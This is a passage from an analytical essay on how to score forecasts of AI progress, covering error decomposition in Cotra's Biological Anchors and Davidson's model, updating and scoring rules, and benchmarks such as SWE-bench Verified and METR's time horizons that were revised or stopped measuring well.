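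In November the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

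It is too early to treat this question as resolved, because the speed-up is an estimate and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to threefold progress. If we did treat it as resolved, a forecast of 4% would get a Brier score of 0.92 and a log score of −3.2. The 4% came from the model, and the authors' own views can differ from it. Still, they treated the miss as a serious failure of the model and looked for explanations.

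They were right not to assume that the model was sound and had merely been unlucky. Suppose someone had been 90% sure of a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and had kept 10% for an alternative that gave it 40%. Before the news, that person's overall probability was:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%

The alternative accounts for 4 points of that 7.6%, so once the speed-up has happened, the alternative is 53% likely, up from 10%. A sensible forecaster would revise their forecast a lot after news like this, and a small revision would be more worrying than a large one.

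In August, Lifland gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies about 19% by the end of 2027 if his probability rose steadily between those dates. By November, all the authors thought an SAR likely in 2027. An SAR would almost certainly also count as an AC, so Lifland's probability of an AC by the end of 2027 must have risen above 50%. A rational forecaster who starts at 19% reaches 50% at most 38% of the time. For Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August forecasts, the same method gives a starting point of about 30% and a limit of 60%. Kokotajlo was already at about 50%.

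None of these revisions looks unreasonable by itself. We can't strictly test the whole series, though, because the authors' condition about slowdowns was unclear before August and changed in November. Some of the movement may therefore come from changes in what they were forecasting.

The November news also changed how an older forecast looks. In April 2025, Lifland put his median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than an AC, at 2030, later than the December 2028 date a model gave. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, since 2030 now looked more accurate. By November he expected an even more capable AI in 2027. If he was right, the model's date was closer and his adjustment was a mistake. Neither judgment counts as a score, because the milestone hadn't arrived.

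### Holding people to their first number

The best reason to score the first public forecast is that other people may have acted on it. Investors, officials and students choosing careers can't go back and use the corrected version. The first forecast is also harder to manipulate than the last, which almost anyone can get right by waiting.

Scoring only the first forecast penalizes people for forecasting early. Kokotajlo's first dates from 2018, when few people expected what was coming. Someone who waited until 2025 could have made a much better first forecast without having better judgement. It is fairer to compare forecasts made around the same time. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050, and by the end of that year Kokotajlo's forecast for his point of no return was 2030. If AGI arrives around 2030, he will deserve a lot of credit for that forecast, although it was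 neither his first nor his last.

Metaculus's "peer" score makes this kind of comparison by measuring how much better a forecaster's log score is than those of everyone else on the same question. If A had said 20% when everybody else said 5%, and the event happened, A's peer score at that point would have been +139, even though the 20% looks like a bad miss when scored alone.

It can also be unclear what someone's first number was. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The year in the title was closer to a mode, the most likely year. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for later comparing that mode with a new median and reporting the whole difference as a change of mind. A judge has to compare the same statistic at both dates, and forecasters who put a year in a title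 should expect people to remember it.

The case for crediting revisions is that we mostly want forecasts to help us decide what to do next, so we need forecasters who notice when they are wrong. According to Schuler and colleagues, earlier research found that people who update regularly and in small steps are more accurate. Part of that advantage may come from the measure itself, because a score averaged over time rewards updating. Still, it would be odd to prefer a forecaster who keeps saying 2050 after the evidence has changed.

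Metaculus uses time-averaging because it wants its published forecasts to stay current. It admits that the method can give a poor score to someone with good judgement who didn't have time to keep updating. One remedy it proposes is a separate ranking based on the forecast in effect when 10% of a question's lifetime has passed. For the ten-year question above, that would be January 2021, when B was well ahead.

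The fairest way to judge old AI forecasts is probably to score each one for as long as the forecaster held it, and also to score whichever forecasts were current on a few fixed dates. Cotra would be scored on her forecast of 2050 until she revised it in 2022, and on 2040 after that.

The judge should choose the dates before knowing the outcome. Here is how far off four of Kokotajlo's medians would be if AGI arrived at the end of 2027 or at the end of 2030, treating a median given only as a year as the middle of that year.

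| Forecast | AGI at the end of 2027 | AGI at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (2070) | 42.5 years too late | 39.5 years too late |
| November 2020 (2030) | 2.5 years too late | 0.5 years too early |
| December 2022 (2027) | 0.5 years too early | 3.5 years too early |
| January 2026 (December 2030) | 3 years too late | correct |

In either case an admirer could find a forecast that was nearly perfect, and a critic could find one that was forty years out.

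## Can a forecast be rerun with the inputs that really occurred?

Some forecasters predict a few inputs, such as how fast spending will grow and how fast chip prices will fall, and use a model to calculate a date from them. If the date later looks wrong, someone judging the forecast can rerun the same model with the inputs that really occurred. Scott Alexander's defence of Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors relies on a calculation like this.

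### Splitting the error in two

The calculation is:

total error = [model with predicted inputs − model with actual inputs] + [model with actual inputs − outcome]

The first bracketed term is the input error, and the second is the model error, which would remain even if the forecaster had known the inputs in advance. The two always add up to the total error, because the model's output with the actual inputs cancels out.

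Suppose a model predicts a milestone for 2050, but predicts 2035 when rerun with the actual inputs. If the milestone arrives in 2030, the original forecast was 20 years too late, with 15 years due to input error and 5 to model error. If it arrives in 2045, the original forecast was only 5 years too late, because the inputs made it 15 years later and the model error made it 10 years earlier. In that case, a forecaster who had used the same model with the correct inputs would have been off by 10 years instead of 5.

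Climate scientists have good reason to split errors this way, because a modeller has to assume how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which depends more on economics and politics than on physics. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed. The researchers then allowed for differences between the greenhouse gases and other influences the modellers had assumed and those that really occurred. They did this by comparing how much warming each model predicted for a given amount of extra heating, without rerunning the models. On that comparison, 14 of the 17 matched.

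James Hansen's 1988 climate projection improved when given the real inputs, as its physics was much better than its assumptions about pollution. Its middle scenario overestimated warming by about 50%, largely because Hansen and his colleagues assumed that methane and some industrial gases would increase more than they did.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes a similar correction when it reviews its forecasts. Its budget projections assume that current laws will generally stay the same. Suppose it projects a deficit of $1,000 billion, Congress then passes a tax cut that costs $200 billion, and the deficit turns out to be $1,300 billion. The CBO would remove the $200 billion and count the other $100 billion as its error. This is a fair defence by the tests given earlier, because the CBO announces the assumption beforehand, anyone can check which laws Congress passed, and it makes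 the correction whether or not the projection looks better afterwards. It doesn't correct for a recession it failed to foresee, because forecasting the economy is part of its job.

In Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI, input error is easy to separate from model error. Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), so his input was almost exactly right. Rerun with the actual date, his model predicts human-level AI in 2008, but matching the brain's estimated speed was not enough to produce it. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, his total error will be −20 years, made up of +2 years of input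 error and −22 years of model error.

### How Biological Anchors arrived at 2050

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this impact measurably as making the economy grow ten times faster, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25.

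She split the question into how much computing power the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when somebody could afford that much. She measured computing power by the total number of arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations.

Nobody knew how many operations a transformative AI would take, so Cotra estimated the number using six comparisons with biology. This table is based on a summary by the research group Epoch AI.

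| Comparison | Operations needed (central estimate) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
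| All the activity of animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

The "horizon" is roughly how much data a network has to process before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra measured it by how long a person would take to process the same amount. A short horizon runs from a second to about 17 minutes, a medium one up to about 12 days, and a long one up to about 32 years. Training with a longer horizon needs more computing power because the network has to process more data for each lesson. Cotra considered the horizon's length the largest uncertainty in her report.

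Added up from the top of the table, the weights reach 30% after the genome and 60% after the medium horizon, so the halfway point falls within the medium-horizon estimate, at around 3 × 10³⁴ operations. That is eleven or twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3 took, which fits Alexander's figure of twelve.

Cotra then forecast three trends that would close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given task every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would grow very quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

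If we use two and a half years for the algorithms, the trends after 2025 multiply to:

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) = 2^1.3 ≈ 2.5

So effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year and take 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's full calculation was more complicated but gave a similar answer. It put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

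### Davidson's extension

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in a report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra had assumed that trends in algorithms and chips would continue. In Davidson's model, progress depends on how much people invest in research, and AI does more of that research as it improves, which speeds up further progress in AI.

Davidson kept Cotra's estimates of how much computing power training would need, but his median was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Biological Anchors. He attributes the difference to the feedback loop, a higher limit on spending, and the possibility of running trained AI on enormous amounts of computing power. Changing the model's structure therefore moved the date by up to ten years before anyone corrected the growth rates.

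### What the reruns give

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander breaks down the gap between the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and the 10.7-fold growth that occurred. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they didn't account for developers running training for longer. Their big mistake was about algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year. Algorithms improved by 200% a year, so each year the same computing power could do three times as much.

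To see how much this matters, we can divide the gap of twelve orders of magnitude by the growth in orders of magnitude per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the growth rate:

At 3.6-fold growth: 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years

At 10.7-fold growth: 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years

We can also correct one input at a time. If Cotra expected total growth of 3.6-fold, with algorithms contributing 1.3-fold, she must have expected physical computing power to grow about 2.8-fold. By Alexander's figures, it grew 3.6-fold, which happens to equal the total she expected.

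| What we put in | Growth a year | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, according to Alexander | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Only physical computing power corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

This supports Alexander's claim that correcting the algorithms alone would have brought Cotra very close to today's forecasts. But the first row is odd, because if Cotra had expected steady 3.6-fold growth, she should have forecast about 2042 rather than 2050.

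The explanation is that she expected a rapid increase until 2025 and slower growth after that. Davidson's growth rate also falls. In a simplified version of his model without the feedback loop, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold once developers can't devote a bigger share of the world's chips to a single training run. Alexander's 3.6 lies between those figures, so it may be an average over some period.

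It also explains most of the disagreement between Alexander's figures and those in John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model, on which Alexander relies. The update gives expected growth of 2.5-fold a year and actual growth of 12-fold. The 2.5 comes from the default settings of the model's online version, in which the inputs that drive effective compute start out growing slowly. The gap takes 30 years to close at 2.5-fold growth and 11 years at 12-fold.

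The figures 10.7 and 12 differ only in their estimates of growth in physical computing power, since both use Epoch's estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Crox notes that Epoch's numbers are not quite consistent. Epoch found that spending grew 2.6-fold a year and that hardware became about 35% more cost-effective, which multiply to 3.5-fold growth, but its headline estimate for the growth of computing power was 4.6-fold. Longer training runs might account for some of the difference. Using 10.7 instead of 12 changes the date by less than a year. The choice between 3.6 and 2.5 as the original assumption matters much more, because it changes the input error from about 10 years to nearly 20.

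### Correcting an input and refitting the model

Crox made two changes when he reran Davidson's model, and Epoch's growth rates were only one of them. So Alexander isn't quite right when he writes that the rerun gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers.

| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | late 2034 |
| New estimate of what AI can already do, only | 2032 |
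| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of around 2030 also reflects more cautious and more aggressive scenarios, and growth slowing as training becomes too expensive.

Crox also cut the effective compute needed for full automation by nearly four orders of magnitude, from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³². He started from AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had an effective compute of about 10²⁷ operations. He estimated that they could automate about 2.5% of AI research work. He then used Davidson's guess that going from 1% to 100% automation would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute.

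This is a reasonable way to make a new forecast, but it doesn't correct an input in the same sense. People have measured the growth in computing power, but nobody can measure how much computing power full automation needs until somebody achieves it. Crox inferred a new number from what AI could do in 2024, which Cotra couldn't have known in 2020 and Davidson couldn't have known in early 2023. He calls this the more debatable of his changes and says his 2.5% figure is hard to support with data.

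A judge who allows this kind of refitting can make almost any model look accurate. At 12-fold growth, each tenfold cut in the requirement brings the date forward by about eleven months, so anyone who wants an earlier date can get it by lowering the requirement. The fair rerun of Davidson's model therefore changes only the growth rates, and it gives late 2034. Any gap between that date and the real one is model error, even if a bad estimate of the requirement caused it.

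The effect of one correction also depends on which others have already been made. In the table, the new growth rates bring the date forward by five or six years if we put them in first, but by only three or four if we change the requirement first, because lowering the requirement leaves less of a gap for faster growth to close. A judge should give both numbers, since someone could quote only one to exaggerate or play down the role of the growth rates.

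Even the growth rates in a rerun are only partly observed. By 2025 there were five years of data, and any rerun has to assume what happens after that. In the simple calculation, five years of 10.7-fold annual growth covers about five of the twelve orders of magnitude. If growth then fell back to 3.6-fold, the rest would take until 2037. So about half of the ten-year difference between 2042 and 2032 comes from growth between 2020 and 2025, and half from assuming that this growth will continue. Crox thought it would continue only for a while. He expected growth in physical computing power to slow from fourfold to about 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, because the data centres would otherwise cost each company hundreds of billions of dollars.

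### Where the bad number came from

Cotra's forecast for algorithms relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition programs. They found that by 2019 a program could match the performance of AlexNet, a program from 2012, with 44 times less computing. The computing needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year.

Cotra then slowed this to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that image recognition was a narrow task with a clear test, so researchers could work directly on doing it with less compute. Nobody could do that with transformative AI, because it did not exist yet, and it might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

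Those readers would have been right. Alexander says later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is faster on hard tasks because there is more left to improve. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Still, Cotra's adjustment caused less than half of the error. The simple calculation gives 2042 with the rate she chose, 2038 with the study's unadjusted rate, and 2033 with the real rate.

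Cotra's error about algorithmic progress can accurately be described as an error in the model or in the input, depending on how the input is defined. If "algorithmic progress" means the fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, she had good data, and her mistake was to assume in the model that the same trend would apply to the most advanced AI. If it means the rate for the most advanced AI, she used the wrong number as an input. To avoid this ambiguity, forecasters would have to say in advance how they want each input measured.

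The climate and budget reviews can mostly measure inputs separately from the outcome being forecast. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air without knowing the temperature, and the CBO can list new laws without knowing the deficit. But researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance. If AI suddenly improves, their estimate of algorithmic progress rises, and the rerun gives an earlier date. The "actual input" then includes some of the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

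Another of Cotra's mistakes wouldn't show up in a rerun that changes only one number. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who objected that the model used single values for important inputs such as progress in algorithms. Cotra was very unsure about that value, but the model didn't reflect her doubt. If it had allowed for much faster progress, it would have given early dates a higher probability, even with the same central estimate.

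### Does the structure deserve credit?

Alexander credits Cotra's assumptions about AI progress as well as her arithmetic. She expected AI to improve mainly because developers used more computing power, and it did. She also expected the improvement to be smooth enough to measure, and it mostly was. He argues that her strange comparisons with biology did little harm, because the highest and lowest ones cancel out. If we keep only the most plausible comparison, the answer barely changes.

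The table of weights supports Alexander on the median, since the medium-horizon estimate alone gives nearly the same answer. The LessWrong reply to Alexander objects that this does not justify the method. Its example is an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of help from aliens. The two would cancel out, but a prime minister would have good reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. Cancelling out also protects only the median. The estimated chance of transformative AI by 2030 would still depend on how much weight the lowest estimates received.

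The rerun is a weak test of whether the comparisons with biology were right, because the choice between them matters less when growth is fast. At 2.5-fold growth, effective compute would match the lifetime of a human brain in about 2033 and the whole of animal evolution in about 2065. At 10.7-fold growth, those dates become about 2025 and 2037. All the comparisons except the human lifetime then give dates between 2029 and 2037, so a rerun that lands near 2030 would look accurate with almost any of them. The rerun does count against the human lifetime comparison, since 2025 has passed and the economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, but Cotra gave that comparison only 5% of the weight.

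The AI Futures Project later kept the part of her framework that forecasts when effective compute will reach a required level. But according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, it sets that level using the length of software tasks that AI can complete instead of comparisons with brains.

### What Yudkowsky argued in 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, attacked Biological Anchors long before anyone knew how fast effective compute would grow. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

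Yudkowsky says the arrival of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. We can graph the first, but we know very little about the other two. Moravec had a good graph of computing power and still got the date wrong. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated the mistake with a different biological quantity. He points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything, and he thinks the same is true of how they use computation.

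Cotra's model did include growing knowledge, as the trend in algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that better knowledge does more than reduce the computing power an old method needs. If that were all it did, Cotra's rate would imply that researchers in 2006 could have built a program that played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that first beat a top professional. He thought this was clearly false, because they didn't yet know how to train large networks at all. He expected researchers to look for routes to AGI that needed less computing power and to find some, since three decades is a long time in such a busy field. Even a fairly small shift in method "would obviate your calculations", he wrote, if it cut the computing power required by more than half in two years.

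Costs then fell much faster than that. At threefold progress a year, they halve about every eight months. So what Alexander describes as one bad input is close to what Yudkowsky said would make the calculation useless. They disagree about whether a new method caused it. Alexander says no new paradigm has appeared, and that AI improved quickly because the existing approach, deep learning, succeeded sooner than Cotra expected. He agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, because they could have come about in two ways and Cotra's forecast allowed for neither.

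According to the LessWrong reply, there was a shift of the kind Yudkowsky described. From 2024, developers had great success with test-time compute, the computation an AI does while working on a problem. This explains a large part of the recent speed-up, according to the reply, which also notes that training GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computing power as training GPT-4, while earlier steps between GPT models were about a hundredfold. Biological Anchors counts only the computing power used in training, so it would have missed the shift to test-time compute.

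Alexander accepts that test-time compute changed the trend in the length of tasks that AI can do, but thinks the change was too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the LessWrong reply adds that test-time compute soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training for long. One could also defend the model with Davidson's definition, which treats every improvement in methods as a gain in effective compute and so would make test-time compute an input. But if every surprise counts as algorithmic progress, no new method could show that the model was wrong.

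Yudkowsky's own record is hard to score. He suspected that the GPT design, made bigger but trained the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. AI has gone far beyond that, but developers also changed how they trained it, so nobody has cleanly tested his guess. Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors*, his Astral Codex Ten review of the dispute, that Yudkowsky offered few numbers on dates. The main one was a half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds on 2030. If we treat that as a forecast of transformative AI by 2030, it would have a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Cotra's 8% would score 0.85 if transformative AI arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't. The LessWrong reply says that only the final answer counts and that Yudkowsky was right, but the final answer isn't known yet, and he gave no full forecast to compare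 with hers.

He predicted the argument over reruns. He wrote that by 2040 somebody would look back and say that everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that nobody could know in advance which trend they would choose.

### Were those inputs Cotra's responsibility?

The climate modellers and the CBO can fairly set aside their errors about emissions and laws because they weren't trying to predict those. Cotra was trying to predict progress in algorithms, so her error about it counts against her forecast, just as failing to foresee the recession counts against the CBO's.

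A rerun can still help us decide which parts of Cotra's work to reuse. When she posted the *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she wrote that she had focused mostly on the "high-level structure" and that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well". She also asked people not to share its main graphs widely, because the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She had therefore distinguished the structure from the inputs herself before Alexander did so in her defense.

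A harder objection is that the answer may have influenced the inputs. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggests that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had started with a higher figure for algorithms, she might have unintentionally adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Yudkowsky hints at the same thing in his dialogue by citing Platt's law, an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was thirty years away.

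If the reader is right, the rerun is misleading because it changes one input and assumes the others would have stayed the same. Alexander answers that Cotra had little room to adjust the figure for algorithms, since the study she used was the only one of its kind, and that her other inputs turned out to be roughly correct. The reader replies that two years later Cotra found about five reasons to shorten her forecast, and none of them was simply faster progress in algorithms. She therefore had other ways in 2020 to reach an earlier date. This shows only that she could have adjusted the answer, and the reader admits that it is very hard to test whether she did.

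Cotra's later reasons for changing her forecast are the closest thing to her own diagnosis of it. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra reports that the model had given about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, close to her overall view at the time, and that she had since raised her estimate to 35%. The biggest change was in what she thought a transformative AI would have to do. She had pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, but she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would quickly do the rest. That would take a smaller model and less expensive training. So she shortened her forecast mostly by lowering the requirement, while Alexander would have raised the growth rate.

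A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) gives an explanation close to hers, arguing that Biological Anchors gave late dates mainly because it left out AI speeding up AI research. That would be a model error, the one Davidson set out to fix. The commenter still calls forecasts based on computing power "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches".

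AI speeding up its own development doesn't explain well why effective compute grew far faster than Cotra expected in the years up to 2025. Alexander pointed out in February 2026 that this speed-up had hardly begun, whereas the faster growth had been going on for years. But the explanation has become more plausible since then. In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, an effect that Cotra's model leaves out. If the speed-up continues, her forecast will have had a large input error in its first years and a large model error later.

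### Nobody can calculate the model error yet

The input error is the difference between two answers from the same model, so we can estimate it now. Measuring the model error requires an outcome, and neither Cotra's transformative AI nor Davidson's full automation has arrived. Alexander says the 2030 date "matches the current vibes", meaning it agrees with what other forecasters now expect. But this only compares one forecast with others, which may share its mistakes, especially since some of them use models descended from Cotra's.

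The table shows how the error in Davidson's original model would divide for several possible dates of full automation. The fair rerun gives late 2034, which the table rounds to the start of 2035. A positive number means the forecast was too late.

| Full automation arrives at the start of | Total error | Input error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 2031 | 9 years | 5 years | 4 years |
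| 2035 | 5 years | 5 years | none |
| 2045 | −5 years | 5 years | −10 years |

Alexander's view that the model was sound and the inputs were bad will be correct if full automation arrives around 2035. If it arrives in 2028, which many forecasters now think is possible, the model will have caused more than half of the error. If it arrives in 2045, the original forecast of 2040 will have been closer than the corrected one.

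## What if the thing predicted was redefined or is no longer measured?

Someone has to measure the outcome to work out how wrong a forecast was, but measures of AI seldom last long. Researchers correct mistakes in a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), AI models learn the answers during training, prize organisers give up, or sometimes only the meaning of a word changes.

A forecast has failed if its measure still worked on the due date and showed a different result from the one predicted. If the measure had stopped working by then, nobody can test the forecast. Forecasters who missed have a reason to prefer to say that the measure had stopped working, so it matters whether that happened before or after the due date.

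### A benchmark that broke after the forecast fell due

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source Python programs, which the AI has to fix without seeing the tests that check its work. According to the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027*, the best score by the end of September was 82%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. That score came from running several attempts in parallel and choosing between them, which one commenter thought shouldn't count.

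In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that engineers checked 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

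These figures imply that about 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. An AI that solved every problem except those would score 83.6%, slightly less than AI 2027 had forecast. By April 2026 the top score was 93.9%, according to a co-creator of the benchmark in the online discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A model with that score must have passed at least 50 of the flawed problems, which suggests that it had memorized some of the answers.

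The benchmark's flaws don't excuse AI 2027's miss. AI 2027 forecast a score, the benchmark was still in general use when the forecast fell due, and the actual score was lower than predicted. A forecast for the end of 2026 would be harder to judge. Someone who had predicted 90% by then would be right about the score, but the score would no longer be a good measure of how well AI can write software.

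Even a sound test can measure less than people assume. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of programs in the benchmark to review AI fixes, and they would have rejected many that passed the tests. The score also depends on who runs the test. Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", uses only 484 of the problems. In February 2026 it upgraded the software through which models attempt them, so its earlier and later scores aren't strictly comparable.

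### Converting a score from one test to another

AI 2027 also forecast that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled person scores about 70%. By the time *Checking in on AI-2027* reviewed this forecast, a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified had replaced the original. Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on the new version at the end of September 2025, and an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% a few days later.

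The post treats the two versions as interchangeable. A commenter disagreed because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored much better on the new one. The author replied that OpenAI's Operator had scored worse. We can use each agent's two scores to convert the 65% target, by multiplying the target by the ratio of the scores or adding the difference between them.

| Agent | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | 65% converted by ratio | 65% converted by difference |
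|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28% | 35.8% | 83% | 73% |
| Operator | 38% | 31% | 53% | 58% |

Sonnet 4.5 beats the target if we convert with Operator's scores and misses it badly if we convert with Sonnet 3.7's. The two differences nearly cancel out, so the post may be right that neither version is harder overall. But two agents are far too few to establish that, and a judge who could choose which agent's scores to use could conclude either that Sonnet 4.5 met the target or that it didn't.

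The original forecast missed regardless of the conversion, which only affects how narrowly it missed. The commenter put the best score on the original test at about 56%, even in October.

### METR's revised time horizon

Many forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, depend on METR's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the software tasks that an AI completes half the time. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives old and new estimates for the same models.

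| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (a 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Suppose someone had forecast that GPT-5 would have a time horizon of at least three hours. By METR's estimates, the forecast would have been wrong when METR first tested the model in August 2025 and correct after METR switched to new tasks in January 2026, though the model hadn't changed. But METR's range for GPT-5 was 68 to 281 minutes on the old tasks and 117 to 480 on the new ones. Both ranges include three hours, so neither version of the test could settle the forecast.

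The revision also made progress look faster. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. METR thought the new tasks were an improvement but acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

The AI Futures Project gave METR's revised measure as one reason for shortening its forecasts in April 2026. The project had earlier estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months. Reducing that in the same proportion as METR's figures gives 4.4 months without any new models, close to the estimates the project adopted. It also cited new models and further analysis, but the revised measure alone could account for most of the change in doubling time.

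No single multiplier converts old time horizons into new ones, because the estimates for old models fell while those for recent models rose. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

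By May 2026 the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. In a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and as of September it had added no models since that notice. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

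In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also added more open-ended work, such as designing new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The new tasks may be better evidence of whether AI can do research, but they make comparisons with older forecasts harder.

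Forecasts about month-long tasks, such as Whitfill and colleagues', are also hard to judge because it is unclear what such tasks should include. METR (2026) warned in January that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. Two reasonable people could therefore build different sets of month-long tasks and get quite different trends.

### A question that outlived its prize

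In January 2020 Metaculus opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). About 1,700 people have made forecasts, and in October 2025 their combined estimate was 17 October 2027. One of the question's four criteria is that the AI must reliably pass a Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. In a Turing test, judges exchange messages with people and machines and try to tell which are which.

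The organisers discontinued the Loebner Prize after the 2019 contest, which apparently had no judges. The forum post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the prize's rules from archived web pages. In the 2018 final, each of four judges questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes in each round, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver.

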